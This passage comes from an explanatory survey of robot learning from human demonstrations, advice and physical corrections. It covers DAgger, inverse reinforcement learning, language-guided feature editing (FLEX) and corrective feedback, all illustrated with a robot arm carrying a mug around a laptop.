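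Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering. Recording more laps did not help plain cloning, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger and one new lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed the player right next to one. DAgger's player reached such places in its early rounds, the expert labeled them with the correct actions, and the player learned to get unstuck.

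The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could label thousands of states. It is harder to keep a human teacher labeling for that long, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the need for continual access to the expert as DAgger's main drawback. In some versions, the teacher and the policy also share control during data collection. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that the constant switching makes the robot oscillate, so the expert struggles to give useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the teacher decide when to take over and uses the teacher's actions during those takeovers as labels.

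### How many demonstrations a cloned policy needs

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a cheap arm and a simple task. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, steered an SO-101, whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, through 225 demonstrations of putting a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Cowling then trained four policies on 12 to 200 of these recordings and ran each on ten fixed arrangements of the balls. Two policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had to learn to move the arm from these recordings alone. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, had already trained on recordings from other robots. The table gives successes out of attempts:

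| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

Earlier training on other robots helped π0.5 most when demonstrations were scarce. With 12 or 25 demonstrations, it scored about 40 percentage points higher than ACT. From 100 onwards, ACT scored higher, but 40 attempts per condition are too few to be sure of the difference. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice, the scores differed by an average of 2 out of 10. Cowling cites another group that found a pretrained model ahead of ACT with 160 demonstrations of a different task.

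With more demonstrations, ACT's failures came later in the task. With 12 demonstrations, its gripper usually closed in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts. A hundred demonstrations come to about 28 minutes of recorded movement, which one owner could manage.

The flat results at 100 and 200 demonstrations do not prove that more demonstrations stop helping. Cowling trained each policy for the same number of steps regardless of the amount of data, so a policy with 200 demonstrations was trained on each moment about 17 times less often than one with 12. The training method can also matter more than the data. When Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of π0.5's parameters, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When a much larger part was adjusted, as in the table, it succeeded in 130 of 200.

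Cloning can also reproduce behavior that the teacher never meant as part of the task. Cowling's recordings opened with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy learned to copy this pause, so the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses, it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts (the version in the table). Diffusion Policy chose 48 steps, or 1.6 seconds, at a time, so at the start of most uncut recordings the correct output was to stay still for the entire block. SmolVLA, with blocks of 50 steps and uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts. But π0.5 also used blocks of 50 and started every time, so block length cannot be the full explanation.

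Cowling tested only arrangements within the area that the demonstrations covered. For new surroundings, variety seems to matter more than repetition. Cowling cites Lin and colleagues, who found that the number of different environments and objects mattered more than the number of demonstrations in each. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports a result at a far larger scale: success in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75% as Xiaomi added training data from a collection covering more than 1,700 environments.

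### Inferring the reward behind the actions

According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a reward is often easier to specify than the steps of a task, but it is still hard to write by hand, even for putting a peg in a hole when the robot sees only camera images. This difficulty is the paper's reason for inferring the reward from demonstrations.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are always many. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Doubling all the rewards does not change which behaviour is best. More awkwardly, the owner's detour fits "keep away from the laptop", "keep away from the middle of the desk" and "take a longer route".

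Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The algorithm tries to match the average features of the expert's runs. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that matches the averages earns the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. But many policies, and mixtures of policies, can match the same averages.

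Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a rule for choosing among them. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the teacher's average features, theirs is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preferences beyond what the match requires. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

P(path) = e^(θ·f) / Z

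where f lists the path's features, θ the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the arm can carry the mug over the laptop, round its left side or round its right side. The only feature is 1 for crossing the laptop and 0 otherwise. In ten demonstrations, the owner goes left nine times and once, carelessly, goes straight across. The algorithm starts with a weight of 0, which gives each route a probability of 1/3. It then compares the expected rate of crossing, 0.33, with the owner's rate of 0.1 and lowers the weight until they agree. That happens at about −1.5:

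| Route | Times demonstrated | Feature | Probability at θ = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Left | 9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

No feature distinguishes the two sides, so the model gives the right-hand route as much probability as the left, although the owner never went right. Whether that generalisation is sensible depends on what is on the right. If the owner had never crossed the laptop, the weight would fall without limit, so algorithms usually add a penalty for large weights.

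Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and estimated how much the drivers disliked each feature. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8% of the distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best alternative method. The improvement over that alternative was statistically significant but small. They also had a complete road map for planning routes, whereas a robot arm seldom has such an exact model of what its movements will do.

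### Moving the laptop

A robot learns different things from the same demonstration under the two methods. The desk can be divided into a grid of three rows and three columns, with the mug in the middle row on the left, the laptop in the centre and the rack in the middle row on the right. The owner leads the arm from the mug into the back row, two cells to the right, and then forward to the rack. This takes four moves, while the straight route over the laptop takes two.

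A cloned policy that receives only the mug's position learns four pairs, each consisting of a cell on the path and the move the owner made there. An inverse reinforcement learner with a feature for crossing the laptop can infer a minimum penalty for crossing it. If every move has a penalty of 1 and crossing the laptop adds an unknown penalty c, the straight route has a total penalty of 2 + c and the detour has a total of 4. The owner chose the detour, so c is at least 2.

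Now the owner slides the laptop into the back row. The cloned policy takes the mug along the back row as before, straight over the keyboard. The learner that inferred a cost for the laptop sees that the middle row is clear and takes the two-move route. But a learner whose only feature is the centre of the desk would also have explained the original detour, and it behaves differently again:

| Laptop's position | Cloned policy | Inferred cost for crossing the laptop | Inferred cost for crossing the centre |
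|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, as demonstrated | Back row | Back or front row | Back or front row |
| Back row | Back row, over the laptop | Straight across | Back or front row, so it may cross the laptop |
| Removed | Back row | Straight across | Back or front row |

The advantage of inferring a reward therefore depends on having the right features. A cloned policy with a camera would at least receive an image of the laptop in its new place. But if every recording showed the laptop in the centre, the training loss would not determine what the policy should do with that image. Demonstrations with the laptop in several places would help both kinds of learner.

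A second demonstration can settle the ambiguity. With the laptop in the back row, the owner takes the mug straight across the centre. A cost for the centre would have to be at least 2 to explain the first demonstration and at most 2 to explain the second, so only exactly 2 fits both, while a cost for the laptop fits easily. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh study this kind of teaching as "repeated inverse reinforcement learning", in which a learner works through a series of tasks and the person gives a new demonstration each time the learner surprises them by acting suboptimally.

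### Showing a task and merely doing it

These methods usually assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the task well, but people behave differently when they know somebody is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to move across a grid of tiles to a goal. Some of the coloured tiles were safe and others deducted points. Half the participants just earned points for themselves. The rest also earned whatever another person scored on a new grid after watching them.

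The people who were teaching chose paths to show which colours were safe. They visited more kinds of safe tile and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task. The teachers scored just as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, not adapted for teaching, inferred the reward more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the other group's.

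Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher prefers demonstrations that would lead an observer to the right reward:

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ P(observer infers the reward | demonstration)^α

A larger α means the teacher tries harder to be informative. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but must learn whether it may walk on grass. If both are allowed, a person who is simply walking uses each half the time. An observer who starts out undecided will be certain that grass is allowed after seeing someone walk on it, but will put the chance at 1/3 after seeing someone on the pavement. A teacher who wants to show that grass is allowed will therefore choose it 75% of the time if α is 1, and over 99% of the time if α is 5.

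A robot could use this by assuming that the person it watches is teaching. If it expects a teacher to walk on grass whenever grass is permitted, then seeing one walk on the pavement makes it certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty is a mistake if the person was only walking home. A robot that assumes the person is just walking somewhere would put the odds that grass is forbidden at only 2 to 1, and later evidence could still change its estimate.

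Milli and Dragan proved more generally that a robot that wrongly assumes teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes plain doing, provided that each robot responds in the best way to the kind of person it assumes and that people's attempts to teach do no harm. When they tested both assumptions on the data from the coloured tiles, the robot that assumed plain doing was more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. One reason is that people vary. The teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who were asked to teach, while the plain model better described 89.7% of those who were not. In simulation, this mix of people accounted for only part of the gap. Plain doing is the safer assumption for the mug arm, though the evidence comes from small grids with eight possible rewards.

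The benefit of showing may not extend to cloning. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in a paper on communicative demonstrations, describe how a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration takes on special meaning when teacher and learner both know that one is teaching the other. An owner might trace the edge of the laptop with the mug to show what the detour is for. An inverse reinforcement learner could use that as evidence about the laptop, but a cloned policy would probably trace the edge on every run, much as Cowling's policies learned to wait.

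### How demonstrations differ from approval

During a demonstration the teacher controls the robot, so the recording covers the states that a competent person passes through. When the teacher approves or disapproves, the learner is in control, so the judgements cover whatever states it reaches, including its own mistakes. The owner can press minus when the arm drifts towards the laptop, but an arm trained to copy demonstrations has no data about that drift unless the owner deliberately recorded a recovery. However, an arm that learns from approval may have to carry a dripping mug over the keyboard to find out that this is wrong, while the owner can show it a safe path in one demonstration. DAgger combines features of both methods, because the learner visits the states and the teacher supplies the right action.

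The teacher's skill limits the two kinds of learner in different ways. Cloning is meant to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, including hesitations and slips. In the example with ten demonstrations, a cloned policy that samples its actions in proportion to the data would cross the laptop one time in ten. An arm that infers the weight of −1.5 and plans the best route under that weight never crosses, so it does better than its teacher, but only if the teacher's behaviour was good enough to reveal the right weight. With approval, the learner is limited by how well the person can judge, so people have been able to train a game-playing learner that beat them.

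A demonstration also has to fit the robot's body. When the owner leads the arm by hand or steers it with a controller, the robot records movements that it can make. If the owner carries the mug in their own hand while a camera watches, the recording shows the movements of a wrist and an elbow that the robot may not have. Xiaomi reduced this mismatch by having people use a handheld gripper fitted with cameras, but The Decoder reports that the model still had to account for differences between that gripper and a robot arm. A reward for keeping the mug away from the laptop transfers more easily because it does not specify joint movements, though the robot must still work out how to earn it with its own arm. Approval avoids the mismatch because the owner judges movements the robot has just made.

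## Learning from advice and instructions

The owner of the mug arm could also just tell it, "Never carry liquid over electronics." This instruction covers a bowl of soup, or a phone that appears next week, as well as the mug and the laptop, which no single demonstration does. But software has to translate the sentence before the arm can use it. The update formulas for approval work on numbers, such as the one the learner receives when the owner presses the plus button, so they cannot use the word "electronics" directly.

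### From a sentence to a usable rule

Najar and Chetouani break learning from advice into five steps, which go back to Hayes-Roth and colleagues' work on advice-taking programs. The system receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, converts that into a usable form, adds the result to its existing knowledge, and evaluates the advice.

For the mug arm, receiving the advice takes only a microphone or a text box. The internal representation might be a rule:

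IF the gripper holds liquid AND the next move passes over an electronic device, THEN avoid that move.

Turning English advice into a form a program could use once required a purpose-built translator. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) wanted people to be able to advise simulated footballers in English. They wrote English versions of 500 statements in a formal coaching language and trained a program on the pairs. It translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and got most of the others mostly right. However, a mostly correct translation can still reverse the advice if it omits a word such as "never".

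To make the rule usable, somebody has to tie each term to something the arm can measure or do. The arm might detect liquid with a camera or from the weight at its wrist, though a heavy empty mug could register as full by weight. "Electronic device" could be a list of object types. "Over" needs a margin, because a mug 2 centimetres to the side of the keyboard can still drip on it. The owner made none of these choices, and each one changes when the rule applies. Kuhlmann and colleagues avoided part of the problem by giving their players all-round vision, so the software could always check whether a rule's conditions held, whereas a camera on a desk has blind spots.

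### Four places to put the rule

Najar and Chetouani classify advice by whether it changes the reward, the value function, the policy or a single decision. What the advice changes determines whether the robot can later override it based on experience.

In the earlier example without a penalty for the laptop, crossing it is worth 9 and going round is worth 8.1, so a trained arm crosses. Suppose the rule counts as −2 against crossing. If the −2 goes into the reward, each crossing is now worth −2 + 9 = 7. If it goes into the value function, as an amount added to the learned estimate, the arm rates crossing at 7 immediately, but crossing still earns what it always did. With a learning rate of 0.5, the arm's rating of crossing changes as follows:

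| Where the −2 enters | At first | After one crossing | After two | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 9 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Value function | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 |

With the changed reward, the arm crosses once more before the advice takes effect, then goes round every time after that. With the changed value, it goes round immediately, but two exploratory crossings raise the rating above 8.1 again, and the arm goes back to crossing.

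That return is useful if the advice was wrong, for instance because the camera mistook a plastic tray for a laptop. An arm with the changed reward would keep avoiding the tray until somebody removed the penalty. Advice given as extra reward can also bring back the loops that approval creates. Clouse and Utgoff, for example, rewarded a learner for taking the actions its teacher proposed, and a learner may be able to collect such a bonus repeatedly.

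Kuhlmann and colleagues used advice to change the value function. Three of their footballers had to keep the ball from two opponents, and an "advice unit" added 2 to the value of any action recommended by a rule and subtracted 2 from the value of any action discouraged by one. A rule to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres consistently lengthened possession. A rule against passing along the edge of the field did not reliably help. Using several rules together still worked better than no advice, but typically worse than using one rule alone, possibly because conflicting rules cancelled each other out.

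Maclin and Shavlik, in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, inserted rules directly into the neural network that estimates action values. According to lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000), this requires a compiler for the terms of the task, which turns the advice into extra hidden (internal) units. For the mug rule, a new unit could have two inputs, "holding liquid" and "device below", each with a weight of 4, and a bias of −6. With the usual S-shaped output function, the unit gives 0.88 when both inputs are true and 0.12 when only one is. A connection of −2 from this unit to the value of crossing then lowers that value by about 1.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Further training can adjust these weights along with the rest of the network, so the learner can refine a rule as well as keep or discard it. Maclin and Shavlik found that advice improved the expected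 reward at whatever stage of training they gave it.

Advice can also take the form of a constraint on values. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, used a game with two attackers and a goalkeeper. One rule applied when the player was within 15 metres of the goal and saw an angle of at least 25 degrees between the goalkeeper and the goal's centre. It then required

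Q(s, shoot) ≥ 1

Few advisers know what an action value of 1 means, so the researchers also let them say "prefer shooting to passing", which requires only that Q(s, shoot) exceed Q(s, pass) by some margin.

These constraints are soft. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, write the quantity that the learner minimises as

model size + C × misfit with the data + μ × misfit with the advice

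Suppose the estimated value of crossing from experience is 9, the rule caps it at 7, C is 1 and μ starts at 3. Ignoring model size, each point the estimate moves from 9 towards 7 adds 1 to the penalty for misfitting experience and takes 3 off the penalty for breaking the rule, so the estimate settles at 7. Once μ falls below 1, it returns to 9. Maclin and colleagues shrank μ by a factor of e^(−games/2500), so in this example the change would come at about 2,750 games. After 25,000 games, players with preference rules scored significantly better than players with rules about Q or players with no advice. But the two sets of rules differed in content as well as form, so the result is weak evidence that preferences are the better format.

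Advice can also change which action a robot takes without changing the values it has learned. In a method by Pradyot and colleagues, described by Najar and Chetouani, the learner keeps a model of the teacher's instructions beside its own policy and follows whichever is more confident, measured by the gap in probability between the two most probable actions. Suppose a robot arm can go round an area or cross it, and the instruction model gives going round a probability of 0.8 and crossing 0.2, a gap of 0.6. If the arm's own policy is split 0.55 to 0.45, its gap is only 0.1, so the arm follows the instruction model. Once that split reaches 0.95 to 0.05, the gap is 0.9 and the arm follows its own policy. A bad instruction therefore does most of its damage early in learning, while a good one may come too late to redirect an arm that has settled on crossing.

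The simplest option is to override the next action. The owner says "left", the arm goes left this once, and its policy and values stay as they were until it experiences the result. If the instruction was bad, the cost is one bad move, which the learner's own record will count against that move. (Newtonian Action Advice stretches the override out, treating a spoken direction as a push that keeps the learner moving that way for a while.) Rosenstein and colleagues blended the two choices instead:

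action = k × learner's choice + (1 − k) × teacher's choice

Blending carries the same risk as averaging demonstrations. If the arm was going to the right of the laptop and the owner says "left", the mug may end up over the keyboard.

The footballers benefit from being able to forget advice, because their reward measures what the adviser wants, goals or possession, and they should drop a rule that reduces it. But nothing in the arm's reward depends on the laptop, so a learner that checks the mug rule against its reward will find that following the rule lowers its reward by 0.9 points a run, and will drop it. An override doesn't last either, since the arm goes back to crossing when the owner leaves the room. Advice about how to earn the reward can therefore fade, but advice about what the owner wants should be part of the reward, or of a limit on the arm's movements that learning cannot change.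 *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, mentions work by Santos and colleagues that takes the second approach, using language feedback to update the safety constraints on a robot's controller.

### Rules in advance and remarks on the spot

"Never carry liquid over electronics" is general advice because it states when it applies. "Left" is contextual advice, so the robot arm has to infer from the current situation when it applies.

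With a general rule, the teacher doesn't have to wait for the right moment to speak. But Najar and Chetouani point out that the teacher must foresee the situations in which the rule will apply, and must know something about the robot's sensors and movements to word it well. A remark made on the spot is easier to think of, and the teacher can adapt it when things on the desk change. In a fast task, though, the moment may pass before the teacher has finished speaking. The scope of the remark is also unclear. "Left" could apply whenever a laptop is in the way, whenever anything is, or only today.

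However, the arm can work out what an unfamiliar word or gesture means from what its policy would have done in the situations where the owner used it. Suppose the owner says "hup" equally often in three situations, and the arm's policy gives lifting the mug probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The average, 0.7, is the probability that "hup" means "lift". This works only if the arm has already partly learned the task. Other systems learn what words mean from commands paired with demonstrations, or by trying an interpretation and observing the reward.

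### Saying what to do or what matters

A description, such as "It's bad to have a mug over a laptop", gives the learner information about what is good or bad but leaves the action to the learner, unlike an instruction such as "Go left of the laptop". The owner's rule about electronics lies in between, since it forbids an action but applies wherever the objects are. If a pile of books blocks the way round, an arm that treats the rule as a prohibition stays put. An arm that has turned the description into a penalty of 5 crosses the keyboard, because crossing is then worth 4 and staying put is worth 0.

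Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each kind serves better. The answer depends on the horizon, H, the number of choices the learner will make on the strength of one piece of advice. The advice is worth

U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

U(present) is the reward it leads to in the situation the teacher can see, and U(future) is the average reward over situations that may come up later.

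Suppose a robot arm scores 10 today for going left of a laptop and 4 for going right, past a lamp. If told "go left", it scores 10. If given a description that rules out only the keyboard, it picks a side at random and scores 7 on average. On later days the objects are in other places, and the arm averages 2 if it follows "go left" but still averages 7 with the description.

| Choices the arm will make (H) | "Go left" | "Over the laptop is bad" |
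|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |

To test whether people choose this way, Sumers and colleagues had participants guide imaginary tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's colour and pattern determined its value. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, followed by zero, one or three unknown patches. Guides picked an instruction or a description from a menu. The 99 participants who passed the researchers' checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice, and 96 of these participants used both kinds. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting only one patch and descriptions for those visiting more, as the formula predicts.

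The researchers then gave this advice to simulated learners. One that took the words literally earned an average of 0.79 in new patches. Another earned 0.94 by also inferring why the guide had chosen those words and how far ahead the guide was thinking (the guide's horizon). It treated an instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking only about the present patch, so it generalised cautiously. Learners that assumed a fixed horizon earned less, 0.83 and 0.91. When the learners could also use trial and error, one without advice fell 12.14 points short of the best possible total over 25 choices, compared with 10.23 for the literal learner and 9.55 for the one that inferred the horizon.

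These results suggest that instructions are enough when the owner supervises every run, while a robot that works alone needs descriptions. But the simulated learners knew exactly what every word meant, and each choice took only one step. A robot arm told "it's bad to have a mug over a laptop" must still recognise a laptop and plan a path.

### Spoken instructions in current robots

A vision-language-action model has no separate translation step, because training on demonstrations with commands attached teaches the network which movements go with which words. This training may also teach the network to ignore the words. *HINT* (2026) attributes this to an imbalance between the instruction, which is brief, and the images, which drive the robot's movements continuously. If the mug went to the rack in every training example, the network can predict the movement from the image alone, and the arm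 may head for the rack even when the owner says "shelf". To correct this, HINT uses the instruction to identify which object to act on, then tracks that object in the images and feeds its position to the policy throughout the movement. In three long tasks, this substantially improved the choice of object and the success rate.

*RoboThink* (2026) found that robot policies can respond unreliably to language. One policy succeeded in only 51% of episodes when the researchers paraphrased its instructions. They also gave robots written feedback on which way they were drifting. One model, Fast-WAM, changed its movement in the same way even when the text named the opposite direction, so it was reacting to the presence of text rather than its meaning. The paper's own system, also called RoboThink, puts a reasoning agent in front of a policy trained to use such feedback, and that policy did reverse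 its movements when the direction in the text was reversed. The agent can also rewrite a wrong or confusing instruction before the policy sees it. Rewriting instructions raised the success rate of another model, Cosmos Policy, from 76% to 90% without further training.

Even a clear correction can come too late. After a robot had carried out three blocks of movement towards the wrong goal, the right instruction led to success in 7% of episodes. When the robot retraced its movements before starting the new task, success rose to 91%, and Cosmos Policy reached 100%. Retracing returned the robot to positions from which its policy could perform the new task. An arm trained to copy demonstrations fails for the same reason when it drifts away from them. Retracing can help if the arm has moved a mug the wrong way, but not if it has spilled something.

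Some systems store what people say and reuse it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes robots that use spoken corrections both to change the current movement and to train the policy. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the system stores corrections such as "grasp the cup from the top" in a written skill file and uses the file to generate a new policy. Participants in the experiments first correct a robot that has to stand a cup upright on a table. The robot then has to stand a box upright on a shelf, with or without the file, to test whether the earlier corrections save people effort on a related task.

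### FLEX: telling the robot which features matter

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on having the right features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that lets people correct the features by talking. FLEX uses language to determine which features matter and demonstrations to determine how much each one matters.

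The paper's example is close to the mug task. A robot is bringing coffee, and the user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then considers three kinds of edit:

- ADD checks whether the existing features account for the remark. If they don't, the model proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
- GENERALIZE looks for the intention behind the remark and widens the feature, here to all electronics.
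- MASK goes through the features one by one and removes those that don't matter, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then estimates the weights from demonstrations, using the same maximum entropy principle as Ziebart and colleagues, and plans a new path.

The researchers first tested FLEX in small simulated grids. Each method received a faulty set of features, a one-off correction in words and simulated expert demonstrations. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

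| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The third row shows that access to a language model was not enough, since that method used the same one as FLEX. But the model was GPT-4o, and a current one might do better without the three separate steps.

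Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm with seven joints. They rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding of their intent and avoidance of unintended consequences than the method that only adds features, but the differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers had shown participants the path the robot should have taken and asked them to correct it to match, so the corrections didn't express the participants' own wishes. FLEX also learned the intended reward when the researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, though nobody has yet typed corrections to the physical arm live.

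Language models have made the middle part of the translation much easier. Kuhlmann and colleagues needed 500 translated statements for a single sport, whereas FLEX generalizes from "laptop" to "electronics" without any training examples and writes its own code to measure the distance. It relies on what people usually mean, and according to the paper, this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the owner worries about the laptop only because it is borrowed, and doesn't care about the old keyboard next to it, a rule about all electronics is too broad.

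FLEX also ignores the part of a message that is about degree, such as "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop," because it uses the demonstrations to set how much each feature counts. It can also be unclear how long an instruction applies. "Keep away from the laptop" might be a permanent rule or a request for the next ten minutes, while the owner is on a video call. The arm could ask which one the owner means.

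## Learning from corrections and takeovers

When the robot is already swinging the mug towards the laptop, the owner may have no time to speak and just push its forearm to the left. Like the minus button, the push shows that the movement was wrong, but it also shows which way to change it. The push covers only that part of the movement, whereas a demonstration covers the whole trip to the rack.

### One push, four readings

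Suppose the arm's planned path took the mug over the middle of the 30-centimetre-wide laptop, and the push moved the mug 20 centimetres to the left. A learning algorithm can interpret this push in four ways.

The robot can store the corrected movement as a new action label for the situation in which it occurred, then train its policy to reproduce it. This assumes that the teacher meant exactly 20 centimetres.

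The robot can also treat the push as a small shift of its planned path. *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) describes an offset that fades by itself. If the offset shrinks by 10% at each step, a 20-centimetre shift falls to about 7 centimetres after ten steps, and the arm gradually returns to its own route. With a full override, the operator has to steer the arm back by hand.

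Read as a preference, the push means only that the corrected path is better than the planned one. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey recommends treating every kind of teaching as a comparison between what the person chose and what they could have chosen. In the mug task, the policy's output should then be closer to 20 centimetres than to 0. A path 12 centimetres from the middle meets that condition but still crosses the keys, so the arm may need another push.

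Finally, the robot can treat the push as evidence about the reward. If the owner moved the arm, the robot has probably given too little weight to something, such as distance from the laptop. The robot then changes that weight and plans a new path.

| Reading of the push | Next run | Next run if the laptop has moved |
|---|---|---|
| New action label | Swings left at the same place | Still swings left there, unless its training covered other laptop positions |
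| Shift of the path | Heads for the keyboard again | Follows the old plan |
| Preference | Favours paths like the corrected one | Depends on whether it used the preference to learn a policy or a reward |
| Evidence about the reward | Plans a path clear of the laptop | Plans a path clear of the new position, if it has a feature for the laptop |

### Directions without distances

*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes an algorithm for the simplest corrections, which Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed in 2015. It is called COACH, a name it shares with an algorithm that learns from approval. For each dimension of the movement, the teacher gives a signal h of +1 for "more", −1 for "less" or 0 for no correction. The designer sets a fixed distance e, and the algorithm treats h × e as the error in the robot's action.

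A second model, H, predicts which direction the teacher will give in each state, and its prediction sets the size of the step. With a single feature equal to 1, the updates are

H ← H + β(h − H)

change in action = |H| × h × e

Suppose β is 0.5, e is 5 centimetres and "left" counts as +1. Four corrections to the left in the same place raise H to 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, so the steps grow from 2.5 to 4.7 centimetres. Together they move the mug 15.3 centimetres, just past the laptop's edge. If the owner now says "right", H falls to −0.03 and the arm moves back by less than 2 millimetres. Repeated corrections in one direction suggest the policy is far off, and a reversal suggests it is close. Some versions add a small constant to |H| so the step never reaches zero.

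*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the method to neural networks. The extended version adds the error to the robot's action, stores the result as a label and trains the network on the stored labels. But *From Action Labels to Sets* points out that old corrections can contradict newer ones once the policy has improved. If four corrections produce labels of 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres for the same state, a network that fits them all equally will output 12.5 centimetres, which is back over the keyboard.

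### Pushes as evidence about the reward

A conventional robot arm treats a person's push as a disturbance. It gives way like a spring during the push, then returns to its original path. Losey and colleagues argue that people often push on purpose, so the arm should learn from the push and change how it moves for the rest of the current task.

Their algorithm first works out the path the person seems to want. It keeps the start and end of the planned path fixed and bends the part in between in the direction of the push. It assumes that people choose corrections according to

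P(intended path | planned path, θ) ∝ e^(R(intended path) − λ × distance²)

R is the total reward under the weights θ, and the distance is how far the intended path departs from the planned one. The second term stands for effort. A person may stop pushing once the path is good enough, so the corrected path need not be the best one. After some approximations, the update becomes

θ ← θ + α [Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path)]

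where Φ lists each path's feature totals and α is the learning rate. For example, let one feature measure clearance from the laptop and another how upright the mug is, both scaled from 0 to 1. The planned path scores 0.2 for clearance and 0.9 for uprightness. The push raises clearance to 0.6 but tips the mug slightly, so uprightness drops to 0.8. With α at 0.5, the weight on clearance rises by 0.2 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.05. The owner has accidentally taught the arm to care less about spilling.

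To reduce such accidents, Losey and colleagues also tried updating only the feature that changed most, which in this case was clearance. In simulation, a person who tended to pull the arm too close to their own body had to correct it on an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature.

Another simulation compared a robot that learned from a person's pushes with one that only bent its path in response. Each had to carry coffee around a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

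Ten people then corrected a real arm with seven joints as it carried a cup. The three tasks were to keep the cup upright, keep it near the table and keep it away from a laptop. When the robot learned from pushes instead of treating them as disturbances, participants pushed for less time and with less force, and its paths were closer to the intended ones. They rated its understanding at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the robot that did not learn, but they did not find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the goal and shown participants the desired path, and in each task the robot already had the one feature it needed to learn about.

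In a second study, with 12 people, updating one feature at a time gave clearly better results when two weights were wrong. When only the height above the table was wrong, this method protected the cup's angle from accidental changes but learned the height less accurately. The choice of update made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

### Corrections the robot has no feature to explain

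This update can only change the weights of features the robot already has. Suppose the mug arm measures its distance from the owner but not from the laptop, and the owner sits on the left. A push to the left brings the mug closer to the owner, so the arm infers that the owner likes it nearby, and more pushes strengthen the mistake.

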